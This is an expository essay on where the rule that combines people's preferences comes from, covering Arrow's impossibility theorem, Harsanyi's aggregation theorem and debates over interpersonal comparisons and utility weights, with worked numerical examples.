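# Deriving or Choosing the Rule That Combines People's Preferences, from Harsanyi and Rawls Onward

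## What is an aggregation rule, and who is supposed to supply it?

An aggregation rule is a procedure that turns many people's preferences into one ranking of options for the group. Majority voting is such a rule, and so is adding up everyone's benefits. Welfare economics, the branch of economics that evaluates whether policies leave people better or worse off, needs such a rule for nearly all its work, because most policies help some people and hurt others. Social choice theory studies the rules themselves, largely by stating conditions that a good rule should meet and proving which rules meet them. Since the 1930s, writers in both fields have disagreed about where the rule comes from. It may follow from the preferences of the people concerned. If it does not, the analyst (the economist, philosopher or official who evaluates the options) has to supply it.

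### Preferences, utilities and comparisons between people

A person's preferences rank options as better, worse or equally good. Economists usually assume that a person can compare any two options, and that someone who prefers x to y and y to z also prefers x to z.

A utility is a number that represents how high an option stands in one person's ranking. Ordinal utilities show only the order, so 3, 2, 1 and 100, 7, 2 are equivalent. Cardinal utilities also show the relative sizes of the differences. The standard way to measure them is with gambles. If someone is indifferent between a flat for certain and an even chance of either a house or a caravan, the utility of the flat lies halfway between the other two. Economists call the result von Neumann–Morgenstern utility. Its zero and unit are arbitrary, like those of the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales.

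None of this connects one person to another. An analyst needs interpersonal comparisons to do that, and there is more than one kind. "Ann is better off than Ben" compares levels. "Ann gains twice as much from the policy as Ben loses" compares changes, and it can be meaningful even when nobody can tell whether Ann or Ben is better off.

A social welfare function is an aggregation rule written as a formula: it gives each option a single number computed from everyone's utilities. The planner, a real or imagined decision maker, then picks the option with the highest number. The best-known formula is utilitarian addition, in its plain form

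W = u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ,

where u₁ is the utility of person 1, and so on. Maximin looks only at the person who is worst off:

W = min(u₁, u₂, …, uₙ).

Between these two lies the isoelastic family, defined for positive utilities:

W = Σ u^(1−α)/(1−α), with α ≥ 0.

At α = 1 the formula would divide by zero, so the sum of the logarithms of the utilities replaces it. α is an inequality aversion parameter, applied here to utility rather than to income or health. A small gain to a person at utility u adds to W in proportion to u^(−α). With α = 0, every gain counts the same and the formula is the plain sum. With α = 1, a small gain to someone at utility 1 counts ten times as much as an equal gain to someone at utility 10. As α grows without limit, the ranking approaches maximin.

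### One choice under four rules

Suppose for the moment that three people's utilities are fully comparable. Policy A gives them utilities of 10, 6 and 1, and Policy B gives them 6, 5 and 4. If we move from B to A, the first person gains 4 units, the second gains 1 and the third loses 3.

| Rule | Policy A | Policy B | Higher ranked | What must be comparable between people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 2 votes | 1 vote | A | nothing |
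| Sum | 17 | 15 | A | gains and losses |
| Sum of square roots | 6.61 | 6.69 | B | gains, levels and the zero point |
| Maximin | 1 | 4 | B | levels |

The square-root row is the isoelastic formula with α = 1/2, apart from a constant factor of 2 that does not affect the ranking. As α rises, the recommendation switches from A to B at about 0.44. Two analysts who agree on every fact about the three people will therefore recommend different options if one sets α at 0.4 and the other at 0.5.

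The last column of the table follows the philosopher Christian List's entry *Social Choice Theory* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which classifies rules by the comparisons they require. The same example shows why these requirements matter. Suppose each person's utilities come from choices between gambles, so that the unit is arbitrary. An analyst may then multiply the third person's numbers by ten without misdescribing anybody's preferences. The sum becomes 26 for A and 51 for B, so B now wins. If levels are arbitrary too, the analyst may add 20 to both of the third person's original numbers. The worst-off person then has 6 under A and 5 under B, so the maximin choice changes from B to A.

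The square-root rule is even more sensitive to how utilities are measured. Adding 10 to everyone's utility under both policies changes no gains, losses or relative positions, but the totals become 11.79 for A and 11.61 for B, which reverses the ranking. A rule that gives extra weight to low utilities needs a fixed zero to define what counts as low.

Only the majority vote gives the same result after all these changes, because it depends only on how each person ranks the options, so it doesn't account for how much the third person loses.

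### From Robbins to the compensation test

Before the 1930s, many economists were willing to compare and add up different people's satisfactions. Alfred Marshall, Francis Edgeworth and Arthur Pigou built a theory of economic policy on doing so. In *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science*, the London economist Lionel Robbins (1932) attacked the scientific standing of those comparisons. He objected to presenting an ethical assumption as a finding of economics, though he thought it desirable that economists should have "speculated long and widely" on ethical matters. In *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, a 1938 reply to the economist Roy Harrod, he described the practical implications of their differences as "very slender" (Robbins 1997, a reprint).

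Others saw large implications, since an economist who may not compare people seems unable to recommend anything that hurts anyone. In *The Foundations of Welfare Economics*, the British economist John Hicks (1939) compared measuring an economy's success to taking a temperature with a great many thermometers that work on different principles, because an economy contains as many scales of preference as it has people. Hicks saw three ways out. The first is for the investigator to substitute their own thermometer, which Hicks dismissed as the way of the prophet and the social reformer. The second is to combine the readings, but this requires weights, and Hicks saw no reason to choose one set over another, even a set of equal weights.

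The remaining way out, which Hicks adopted, was Nicholas Kaldor's compensation test. Kaldor proposed it in a 1939 note responding to Harrod's discussion of the Corn Laws, which restricted grain imports to Britain. Their repeal in 1846 made bread cheaper at the landlords' expense. According to the encyclopedia article *Welfare Economics*, Harrod argued that the community's gain exceeded the landlords' loss only if we assume that the people affected count as equals in some sense. Kaldor's test doesn't need that assumption. A change passes if the gainers could fully compensate the losers and still be better off.

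Suppose the first two of the three people would pay up to $900 and $100 to have A in place of B, and the third would accept A in return for $600. A passes the test, since $1,000 exceeds $600. If the payments are made, nobody loses and few people would object. But the test does not require them, and without them the third person drops from 4 to 1. An analyst who recommends A on this basis has in effect given a dollar the same weight in everybody's hands, and Hicks's remark about equal weights applies to dollars as well. Hicks was uneasy about this, and wrote that past reforms had mostly gone through without compensation, so that economic progress had "accumulated a roll of victims". Yet Hicks held that whether to compensate was a question of distribution, for which no generally acceptable principle could exist.

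The economist Tibor Scitovsky found that the test also has a logical fault. It can rank x above y and also y above x, in which case it can't help a planner choose between them. This happens because redistributing what is available in x may make everyone better off than they are in y, and the same may be true with x and y swapped.

### Bergson, Samuelson and an openly stated formula

A different response to Robbins was to admit the value judgements and write them down. The American economist Abram Bergson introduced the social welfare function for this purpose in *A reformulation of certain aspects of welfare economics* (1938). He looked to the values prevailing in the community for its content, which answers the question of who supplies the rule only where the community agrees. If a third of its members would set α at 0 and the others would set it at 2, there is no prevailing value to write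 into the formula.

Paul Samuelson developed Bergson's approach in *Foundations of Economic Analysis* (1947) and gave the analyst a more modest role. He wrote that economists may legitimately work out what follows from various value judgements, whether or not they share them. Under this reasonable division of labour, an economist can report that A is best if α is 0.4 and that B is best if α is 0.5, and leave the choice of α to somebody else. But Samuelson's statement leaves open who should choose α and how a divided society would do so.

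### Arrow's theorem

Kenneth Arrow took up the case of the divided society in *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* (1950), which became part of his book *Social Choice and Individual Values* a year later. He began with an old puzzle about majority voting. Three voters rank disarmament, cold war and hot war. The first ranks them in that order. The second ranks cold war first, then hot war, then disarmament. The third ranks hot war first, then disarmament, then cold war. Majorities of two to one prefer disarmament to cold war, cold war to hot war, and hot war to disarmament. These majority preferences form a circle, so they don't give a ranking of the three options.

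Arrow wanted to know whether some cleverer procedure would avoid the trouble. In the form now usual, the theorem imposes five conditions on an aggregation rule that takes people's rankings as its input:

- It works for every combination of individual rankings.
- It always produces a complete and transitive ranking for the group.
- If everyone prefers x to y, the group prefers x to y.
- The group's ranking of x and y depends only on how individuals rank x and y, and not on their opinion of some further option z.
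- No single person's preferences settle the group's ranking regardless of everyone else's.

With three or more options and at least two people, no rule meets all five.

Arrow's proof for two people is short. Suppose the first person prefers x to y, the second prefers y to x, and the rule makes the group prefer x to y. Now let the first person rank the options x, y, z, and let the second rank them y, z, x. The group prefers x to y by supposition, and y to z because both people do, so it must prefer x to z. The group's preference between x and z therefore matches the first person's and not the second's, and by the fourth condition this will happen whenever they disagree about x and z in that way. Repeating the step for the other pairs makes the first person a dictator, which the fifth condition forbids. The same argument rules out a group preference that matches the second person's when the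 two disagree. The group must therefore be indifferent whenever they have opposite preferences about a pair. But let the first rank x, y, z and the second z, x, y. The group prefers x to y because both people do, and it is indifferent between y and z because they disagree, so it must prefer x to z. But they also disagree about x and z, so the group must be indifferent between those two, which is a contradiction.

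Arrow's theorem applies only to rules that use people's rankings and make no comparisons between people, so it does not prove that no reasonable rule exists. Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that the impossibility remains when rules can also use cardinal utilities, as long as these cannot be compared across people. As List explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, maximin meets the counterparts of all five conditions once utility levels are comparable, and the sum of utilities does so once gains are comparable. Comparisons therefore leave more than one rule to choose from, and these rules can give different results, as they did in the three-person example, which assumed every comparison one could want.

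### Tastes, values and the person who picks the formula

Arrow's paper also distinguishes tastes from values, which bears on the source of the rule. A person's tastes rank social states by what that person consumes in each, while their values rank them by everything the person cares about, including general standards of equity. Arrow conceded that the line is blurred, since someone may enjoy a neighbour's well-kept lawn almost as much as their own. He argued that deciding which preferences to discard is itself a value judgement, even when some preferences seem to many readers to be none of the holder's business. Formally, a man's dislike of factory smoke on his grounds is no different from his distaste for heathenism in Central Africa. A general theory of social welfare would have to take in people's whole systems of values, "including values about values".

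The distinction between tastes and values changes what the rule is for. Bergson's function takes tastes as its input and expresses ethical views that Arrow described as "assumed to be unanimously held". Arrow's own procedure takes values as its input, and he called it, in effect, a method of choosing which Bergson function to apply. On that reading, the input includes people's opinions about fairness as well as their wish for more bread or more leisure. The theorem then implies that those opinions may be too diverse to combine, and Arrow concluded that a society's ethical norms would have to be fairly similar for a ranking to emerge.

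Charles Manski, an economist at Northwestern University, complains that later economists mostly went back to tastes and supplied the ethical judgments themselves. In *What is the General Welfare?*, Manski (2025) calls a social welfare function "personalist" if it depends only on the welfare of individuals, and argues that welfare economics only partly meets this description. Analysts assume what people's preferences look like, usually that people care only about their own circumstances. They also pick the aggregation rule, typically some version of utilitarian addition, without trying to find out how members of the population think their preferences should be combined. In the paper's October revision, Manski traces this to a habit of treating the rule as a "normative meta-decision" by a planner who stands outside society.

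Manski accepts conjecture in which an economist asks which policy would be best under an assumed formula, as Samuelson allowed. But an economist who argues that the formula is the right one must also explain why society as a whole should share that view. Manski thinks the two exercises are easy to confuse, and that some researchers choose formulas because they support policies the researchers already favour. The economist Anthony Atkinson made a related complaint in 2001, that economists spend little time investigating the values on which their analyses rest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Economics and Economic Justice* quotes the passage.

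The charge seems to describe the field fairly. It is a criticism only if the rule ought to come from the people it governs. Someone who thinks that fairness between persons is a matter for argument, like any other ethical question, will not be troubled that no one surveyed people about it. Manski's point is strongest against economists who say that their analysis respects people's preferences and nothing else.

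### Four meanings of "derived from preferences"

People who say the rule can come from people's own preferences have meant at least four different things by this, and evidence for one is seldom evidence for another.

A theorist may choose axioms and deduce from them the rule that combines the utilities people supply. The economist John Harsanyi did this in 1955. He proved that if individuals and the group all choose consistently among gambles, and the group follows the individuals whenever they all agree, then the group ranks options by a weighted sum of individual utilities.

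A rule may also be one that people would agree on behind a hypothetical veil of ignorance, which hides which member of society each of them will be. Someone with an equal chance of being any of the three people in the example expects a utility of 5.67 from A and 5 from B, and chooses A if they want to maximize expected utility. If they look only at the worst possible outcome, they choose B. Harsanyi defended the first way of choosing, and the philosopher John Rawls defended the second. Nobody has ever made such a choice, so the claim that people would agree on a rule is a claim about what rational people would do.

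Inference from behaviour or policy works backwards from real decisions. If a legislature could have had A and passed B, and if it was following some isoelastic formula, its α must have been above 0.44. The calculation is easy, but it depends on the assumption that the legislature was following such a formula, and legislatures have many other motives. The number also reflects only the values of whoever made the decision, and the third person in the example may have had no part in it. Manski considers inferring the meaning of "the general Welfare" in the United States Constitution from the laws that Congress has passed. He thinks this might be straightforward if Americans agreed on what the nation should seek, but they evidently do not.

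Elicitation means asking people how their interests and those of others should be combined, or giving them decisions that reveal their views. It is the only one of the four approaches that asks the group's members about the rule itself. It can also leave an analyst with as many rules as there are respondents. Suppose the three people name values of α of 0, 0.3 and 2. The first two answers select policy A and the last selects policy B. Choosing among the answers requires a second-order rule, which combines people's views about rules. Manski would like economists to elicit these views, but accepts that a planner would have to specify the second-order rule.

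## Can the rule be deduced from rationality and unanimity?

Most people would accept that a group's choices should be consistent, and that if every member prefers one policy to another, the first is better for the group. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, showed that when policies have uncertain results, only weighted sums of individual utilities satisfy both conditions. Economists now call this result the social aggregation theorem. If its premises are as acceptable as they seem, the form of the rule follows from them and nobody has to choose it.

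### The premises

The theorem is about gambles, meaning lists of possible outcomes with a probability for each. A certain outcome counts as a gamble with probability 1. Everyone agrees on the probabilities, as people do about a fair die. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, give the four axioms of expected utility theory, which come to this:

- Completeness: of any two gambles, at least one is at least as good as the other.
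- Transitivity: if p is at least as good as q, and q is at least as good as r, then p is at least as good as r.
- Independence: if p is better than q, then a chance of p with r otherwise is better than the same chance of q with r otherwise.
- Continuity: if p is better than q and q is better than r, then some gamble between p and r is better than q, and some other gamble between p and r is worse than q.

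Anyone who satisfies these axioms ranks gambles by their expected von Neumann–Morgenstern utility, which is the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Harsanyi's premises are then:

- Each person's preferences satisfy the four axioms.
- Society's ranking satisfies them too.
- Society respects unanimity. If everyone is indifferent between p and q, so is society. If somebody prefers p and nobody prefers q, society prefers p.

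It follows that society ranks every gamble p by

W(p) = a₁U₁(p) + a₂U₂(p) + … + aₙUₙ(p) + b,

where U₁ is the first person's von Neumann–Morgenstern utility, a₁ is that person's weight, and b is a constant that makes no difference to the ranking. Economists call the unanimity premise the Pareto principle. Harsanyi's original proof used only the part about indifference, which allows weights of zero or below. The part about preference makes them positive.

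### Why a sum appears

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk prove the theorem with a story about two people and some fruit. A shortened version of their argument works for the following example. Suppose Ann's utilities for options x, y and z are 1, 0 and 0.4, and Bob's are 0, 1 and 0.7. A fourth option, n, gives both of them 0.

Society's ranking satisfies the axioms, so society has its own utility, W, and the W of a gamble is the average of the Ws of its outcomes. We can set W(n) to 0. We have not yet shown any connection between W(z) and Ann's or Bob's preferences.

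Now compare two gambles. The first gives an even chance of z or n, so Ann's expected utility is 0.2 and Bob's is 0.35. The second gives x with probability 0.2, y with probability 0.35 and n with the remaining 0.45. Ann's expected utility is again 0.2, since only x is worth anything to her, and Bob's is again 0.35. Both people are indifferent between the two gambles, so society must be indifferent as well:

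½W(z) = 0.2W(x) + 0.35W(y), and therefore W(z) = 0.4W(x) + 0.7W(y).

The numbers 0.4 and 0.7 are Ann's and Bob's utilities for z. Ann's utility has weight W(x), the value to society of raising her utility alone from 0 to 1, and Bob's has weight W(y), defined in the same way. Both weights are positive, because Ann prefers x to n while Bob is indifferent, and Bob prefers y to n while Ann is indifferent. With suitable probabilities, the same comparison works for any other option.

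So the sum arises because society and its members all evaluate gambles by taking probability-weighted averages, and unanimity requires these averages to be consistent with one another. The argument needs options like x and y, which each differ from n for only one person. Fleurbaey, Salles and Weymark point out in *Justice, Political Liberalism, and Utilitarianism* that Harsanyi relied on a condition of this kind without stating it. Without this condition, the weights may not be unique. If Ann and Bob had identical utilities, for instance, weights of 1 and 1 would produce the same ranking as weights of 1 and 3.

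### What the theorem leaves open and what it excludes

Nothing in the proof determines how large W(x) is compared with W(y). That matters a great deal for the choice between the options:

| Weights (Ann : Bob) | Total for x | Total for y | Total for z | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 : 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.1 | z |
| 3 : 1 | 3 | 1 | 1.9 | x |
| 1 : 3 | 1 | 3 | 2.5 | y |

Option z comes first only while Ann's weight is between 0.75 and about 1.17 times Bob's. All three rows satisfy every premise. Because the unit of each person's utility is arbitrary, the weights have meaning only relative to the scales we use. If we halve all of Bob's numbers, we have to double his weight to keep society's ranking the same. A planner therefore can't follow the instruction "Give everyone equal weight" without first choosing a scale for each person's utility.

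The theorem excludes every formula that isn't a weighted sum, including the sum of square roots. Mongin and Pivato show why with an example in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*. Under one policy, a coin toss decides which of two people gets a utility of 81 and which gets 9. Under another, the toss decides who gets 64 and who gets 25. A planner who adds square roots gets 12 from the first policy and 13 from the second, however the coin lands, and so prefers the second. But both people prefer the first, because it gives each of them an expected utility of 45 rather than 44.5. In trying to protect them from inequality, the planner overrules them both. Forum writers have applied this reasoning to an AI meant to serve many people, and *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* warns that such an AI could make choices bad for everybody unless it maximized a weighted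 sum.

Harsanyi could reach a positive result a few years after Arrow's impossibility theorem because he takes one set of individual preferences as given and describes what society's ranking must look like for that set. Arrow wanted a procedure that would work for every set of preferences, with a condition linking its results from one set to the next. Harsanyi's premises allow society to weight Ann and Bob equally today and 3 to 1 tomorrow, after Bob has changed his mind about z. Mongin (1994) proved a version of the theorem that covers many sets at once and argued that it answers at least one of Amartya Sen's main objections. Mongin and Pivato explain that this framework makes the weights independent of the particular preferences. But its inputs are utility functions rather than preferences, so someone must first choose how to represent each person's preferences as utilities.

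### Is it a sum of well-being?

Classical utilitarians such as Jeremy Bentham wanted to add up people's well-being, whereas Harsanyi's formula adds up numbers inferred from choices between gambles. Sen objected in the 1970s that these numbers need not measure well-being, and the economist John Weymark formalized the objection in 1991.

Suppose we could measure well-being and compare it between people, and everyone's von Neumann–Morgenstern utility were the square root of their well-being. Such people are cautious enough to be indifferent between 25 units of well-being for certain and an even chance of 100 or nothing. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk compare giving two people 5 units each with giving one of them 10 and the other none. Total well-being is 10 in both cases, so a utilitarian is indifferent. But the sum of their utilities is about 4.47 for the equal split and 3.16 for the unequal one,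 so a planner who satisfies all of Harsanyi's premises and weights people equally will prefer the equal split. That planner is a prioritarian, someone who gives more weight to gains in well-being the worse off a person is.

If Ann's and Bob's utilities are likewise the square roots of their well-being, z gives them well-being of 0.16 and 0.49, a total of 0.65, while x and y each give a total of 1. With equal weights, Harsanyi's formula ranks z first, but a utilitarian would rank it below both x and y.

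Weymark also drew attention to how economists write the formula. The axioms concern only how people rank gambles, and any increasing transformation of a person's utilities represents the same ranking. In an example from Fleurbaey and colleagues, each person is described by the cube of their von Neumann–Morgenstern utility. Society then adds up the cube roots of these numbers and ranks every gamble exactly as before. On this view, Harsanyi's formula is a plain sum only because of the notation, so its additive form has no ethical significance.

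Even if Sen and Weymark are right, the theorem still ties the right attitude to inequality in well-being to the right attitude to risk in well-being, as Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note. People often discuss the two separately. If everyone's utility is the square root of their well-being, a planner who treats them alike must use an inequality aversion parameter of 1/2 for well-being. A planner who uses 2 instead will overrule everybody on some gambles. This would be an attractive way to get the parameter from the population, but it works only if everyone has the same attitude to risk in well-being. If Ann is cautious and Bob isn't, no ranking can satisfy Harsanyi's premises and also treat swapping their levels of well-being as making no difference.

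### Four replies to Sen and Weymark

Harsanyi replied impatiently that Sen wanted to maximize a sum of von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities while refusing to call them welfare, which he described as an "elaborate and cumbersome camouflage operation". Harsanyi was right that renaming the numbers changes no decision. But Sen was asking whether the theorem supports utilitarianism, and if well-being has its own scale, separate from these utilities, a utilitarian may choose x where Harsanyi's planner chooses z.

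The philosopher John Broome doubts that well-being has such a scale. In a chapter of the 2008 volume that Fleurbaey and colleagues edited, he argues that we have no clear idea of *how much* better one life is than another until we construct one, and that the most natural way to do so is with gambles. If someone will accept one chance of a gain in exchange for two chances of a loss, it is natural to call the gain twice as large as the loss, much as we say that one object weighs twice as much as another if it balances two of them. Broome admits that this appeal to naturalness adds something to people's preferences, and that adding it has moral consequences.

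Hilary Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, treats this as a question about language. Calling one cubic package "twice as big" as another may refer to the length of its sides, the area of its faces or its volume, and ordinary usage doesn't settle which. Greaves thinks that "well-being" was similarly indeterminate before the 1940s. On this view, Harsanyi gave the term a precise meaning and proved something about it, so there was no separate quantity that he still had to connect with his utilities. Greaves considers other ways of fixing the quantity, such as counting the steps of happiness between two mental states or measuring a hormone. But there is no particular reason to expect these numbers to track how much a change matters to somebody, whereas numbers derived from gambles have at least some connection with that.

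This is a good answer to the charge that Harsanyi merely confused two quantities, but it is less helpful to anyone hoping to derive the rule from preferences alone. If several scales fit what we ordinarily mean by well-being, someone has to choose one, and that choice can determine whether a utilitarian recommends x or z.

Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, by contrast grant Sen an independent measure of well-being. They imagine an observer who ranks outcomes that involve no risk by adding up well-being, as Bentham would have done. They then assume that this observer can extend the ranking to gambles while satisfying the expected-utility axioms and respecting unanimous indifference. By Harsanyi's theorem, the observer's ranking must also be a weighted sum of von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities. Fleurbaey and Mongin prove that both sums can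 represent the same ranking only if each person's utility rises in a straight line with their well-being.

The square-root case shows how the proof works. The utilitarian observer is indifferent between giving Ann 10 units of well-being, giving Bob 10 units, and giving them 5 each. If the observer's ranking were also a weighted sum of square roots, indifference between the first two options would make the weights equal. But with both weights set to 1, the equal split would score 4.47 and the other two options 3.16 each, which contradicts the observer's indifference. Once such cases are excluded, anyone else who meets Harsanyi's premises must rank options by a weighted sum of well-being, though the weights may be unequal.

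The mathematics is sound, so the dispute is now over the assumption about the observer. That assumption can hold only if people are neutral about risks to their own well-being. If Ann and Bob are both cautious about such risks, a utilitarian who accepts the axioms will sometimes have to overrule a choice they agree on. Fleurbaey and Mongin know of no utilitarian who would reject the assumption. A sceptic could answer that some people are cautious, so utilitarians can't promise to respect unanimity about gambles. Greaves objects instead that if "well-being" doesn't refer to a definite quantity, the extra symbols for it are uninterpreted mathematics.

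Mongin and Pivato are more cautious, and they seem right. Sen showed that the axioms don't justify interpreting von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities as well-being. Some critics write as if he had also shown that interpretation to be false, but he didn't.

### A coin toss between two claimants

In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond objected to the premise that society's ranking should satisfy the independence axiom. With equal weights, options x and y have the same total, 1, and differ only in whether Ann or Bob benefits. If society is indifferent between x and y, expected utility theory implies that it is also indifferent between x and a coin toss between x and y. Diamond thought the toss was better, because it gives Bob a "fair shake". The economist Mark Machina later told a similar story about a mother with one present and two children. She would rather draw lots than give it to either child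 outright, and Machina saw nothing irrational in that.

Harsanyi gave two replies. The first was that people who judge on behalf of society should meet the same standards of rationality as anyone else. Sen pointed out that this assumes independence is such a standard, which is what Diamond's example is meant to test. His second reply was that Bob has already had a fair chance, in the "great lottery of life" that determined who would be Ann and who would be Bob. This reply draws on Harsanyi's separate argument about an impartial observer who might turn out to be anyone. Simon Grant and three co-authors countered in 2010 that lotteries over who one is and lotteries over what happens need not obey the same axioms. Bob could also fairly object that a lottery held before he existed is a poor substitute for a coin toss now.

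A defender of independence can instead redescribe the outcomes. "Ann benefits after a fair toss" would then be a better outcome than "Ann benefits because the planner said so", and the axiom would still hold. But if Ann and Bob care only about who gets the benefit, they are indifferent between these two outcomes, and unanimity requires society to be indifferent as well. The redescription fits Harsanyi's premises only if the people concerned already care about fairness.

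Diamond's position has its own problem, however. One person ends up with 1 and the other with 0 whether or not a coin is tossed. If society doesn't mind which of them has the 1, every result of the toss is as good as the result without it, and it is hard to explain why the toss would be better overall. Mongin and Pivato note that this argument requires much weaker assumptions than expected utility theory. To reject it, one has to hold that a chance is valuable to Bob even if he loses.

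People who care about equality disagree about whether to equalize prospects or results. Matthew Adler and Chris Sanchirico compared a policy that gives one person 3 and another person 1 for certain with a policy under which a coin toss decides who gets 4 and who gets 0. The toss equalizes their prospects, at 2 each, but makes the results more unequal. An equally weighted sum is 4 in every case, so a planner who uses it is indifferent between the policies. Someone who thinks the planner should prefer one of them must still choose between equal prospects and more equal results.

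### When people disagree about the probabilities

Few policies have outcomes with objective probabilities, as dice rolls do. Broome's example is whether Scotland will leave the United Kingdom, where well-informed people may reasonably disagree about the probability because there is no objective one. The statistician Leonard Savage showed in 1954 how to infer a person's own probabilities and utilities from consistent choices. Harsanyi's theorem does not carry over to this setting. Philippe Mongin proved in 1995 that its premises contradict one another if two people have different utilities and different probabilities, and agree about at least one pair of options.

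Suppose, for example, that Ann thinks next year will be wet with probability 0.6 and dry with 0.4, and that Bob thinks the reverse. Society adds their expected utilities with equal weights. Ann's utility then counts for 0.6 and Bob's for 0.4 in a wet year, and the reverse in a dry year. But if society also satisfies Savage's axioms, it must value each outcome the same way whatever the weather. Unequal weights don't help, because Ann's importance relative to Bob's will still vary with the weather unless they share the same probabilities.

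Weakening the axioms doesn't help much either. Mongin and Pivato report that the contradiction remains if we replace expected utility with the much milder requirement that an option is better if its consequences are better in every case. We could instead drop the requirement that society value outcomes the same way in all circumstances, but then we could no longer infer definite probabilities from its choices, so it would be unclear what society believes.

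The problem is what Mongin called spurious unanimity. A project might raise Ann's utility by 20 in a wet year and lower it by 10 in a dry one, and do the opposite for Bob. If Ann thinks a wet year is 60% likely and Bob thinks a dry one is, each expects a gain of 8, so both approve, though their forecasts can't both be good. If the possible loss were 25 instead of 10, each would still expect a gain of 2, but their combined utility would fall by 5 whatever the weather. A planner who respected their unanimity would then approve a project that is certain to do more harm than good, at least if their utilities are comparable and count equally.

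In 2004, Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler proposed a repair in which society should follow unanimous preferences only between options whose relevant probabilities everyone agrees on. Society's utility for outcomes is then a weighted sum of individual utilities, and its probabilities are a weighted average of individual probabilities. However, Mongin and Pivato show that agreement about probabilities can also mislead.

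In their example, Ann and Bob both start with probabilities of 0.49, 0.02 and 0.49 for three possible states of the world. Ann then learns that the third is false, and Bob learns that the first is false. Each now gives the remaining likely state a probability of about 0.96 and the second state about 0.04. They agree that a policy which pays off in the first and third states has about a 96% chance of success, so under the repaired principle society should adopt it. But what Ann and Bob know together implies that the second state is the true one, so the policy will fail.

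Another response is to respect unanimity about final outcomes but ignore it about gambles. Broome favours this and regards it as a small loss for the view that preferences determine what is good for a person. But Harsanyi's proof needs unanimity about gambles, so Broome accepts that the case for adding must come from somewhere other than people's preferences. In *Preference Aggregation after Harsanyi*, Hild, Jeffrey and Risse (2008) identify a further problem, which they call "flipping". What looks like a final outcome can be a gamble when described in more detail. "Ann gets the job" seems final, for example, but she may or may not enjoy it. A planner who considers only final outcomes may switch back and forth between two policies as the descriptions become more detailed.

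Disagreement about probabilities is a more serious problem for Harsanyi's project than the dispute about well-being. People who disagree about what a utility number means can still accept the same formula, but when they disagree about probabilities, the formula no longer follows from rationality and unanimity. Nearly every real policy involves such disagreement.

### Who supplies the premises?

The first premise, that each person satisfies the axioms, is an empirical claim about the population, and it is often false. Since the French economist Maurice Allais published his examples in 1953, experimenters have repeatedly found people violating independence in simple choices between gambles. People might satisfy the axioms if they thought more carefully, but an analyst who relies on this would be adding up utilities that are partly the analyst's own reconstruction.

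The unanimity premise uses people's own preferences, but the requirement to follow them is an ethical principle, and it covers their forecasts as well as their wishes. Ann and Bob might reject that principle. If someone explained that they approve the project only because they disagree about the rain, both might want the planner to ignore their approval.

The theorist imposes the premise about society, because Ann and Bob have preferences but society has no mind of its own whose consistency anyone could examine. There may be good reasons to want consistent public decisions, and Harsanyi thought ordinary rationality was reason enough. But the premise can conflict with the members' views about fair procedure. If Ann and Bob both believe that a coin toss is the right way to settle a tie, their shared belief makes no difference under the independence axiom unless their utilities already reflect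 it.

Harsanyi was aware of some of this. Fleurbaey and colleagues explain that he understood society's ranking as the moral preferences of an actual individual considering everyone's interests. According to Mongin and Pivato, he also recognized in 1955 that each such individual would arrive at their own weights. Ann could therefore use weights of 3 to 1 in her own favour, and Bob 3 to 1 in his. Both would satisfy every premise of the theorem, but Ann would recommend x and Bob y.

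## Where do the weights between people come from?

A planner who accepts Harsanyi's premises must add up people's utilities with some set of weights, but the premises don't determine which. Individual preferences can't determine it either, as long as we take each person separately. Suppose Ann and Bob have these utilities for four new options, with each scale built from that person's choices between gambles:

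| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Bob | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

With equal weights, b has the higher total, 1.05 against 1 for a. But the unit of each scale is arbitrary, so we can multiply Ann's numbers by ten without changing any choice she would make, and a then wins, 10 to 1.5. On the original scales, a comes first if one of Bob's units counts for less than 0.95 of one of Ann's, and b comes first if it counts for more.

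Better data on people's choices would not determine the weights. In *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis*, Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey (2024) discuss economists who estimate consumers' utilities from prices and market shares and then average them. The average depends on how the economist scales each consumer's utility, which sales figures cannot settle. Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey avoid this problem by using the median amount of money that consumers would pay for a change in prices. But the median is positive whenever more than half of the consumers gain, so, as in a majority vote, the size of the minority's losses does not affect the result.

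### Preferences about being someone else

Harsanyi tried to find the missing comparison between people in their extended preferences, which are preferences between being one person in one situation and being another person in another. *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being* (Greaves and Lederman, 2016) gives an example in which Makena prefers meat and Laurence prefers fish. Makena may also have a preference between being Makena, with Makena's tastes, eating meat, and being Laurence, with Laurence's tastes, eating fish.

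If everyone had the same extended preferences, including preferences about gambles, those preferences would determine the weights. Suppose everyone is indifferent between two gambles over who to be. One gives an even chance of being Ann under a or Bob under d. The other gives an even chance of being Ann under d or Bob under b. Then Ann's gain from having a instead of d must equal Bob's gain from having b instead of d. One unit on Ann's scale is worth one unit on Bob's, and the planner should choose b.

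Nobody can choose to be someone else, but Greaves and Lederman don't think this makes extended preferences, which are preferences about being one person rather than another, meaningless. A sick person would prefer to be well even when no cure exists, and we understand what it means that John would prefer being Queen Victoria to being Spartacus. It is much harder to see why everyone should have the same extended preferences.

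Harsanyi's answer was that differences in taste have causes. Broome (1993), in *A cause of preference is not an object of preference*, reconstructs the argument. If Ann loves opera and Bob doesn't, something in their biology or upbringing explains it. If we could list every such cause, anyone subject to the same causes would have the same preferences, so a single function, valid for everyone, would take a life and a list of causes and return a utility. We can then treat the causes as part of the life being evaluated. Everyone would be judging an evening at the opera with Ann's ears, schooling and temperament, and they should all agree about it.

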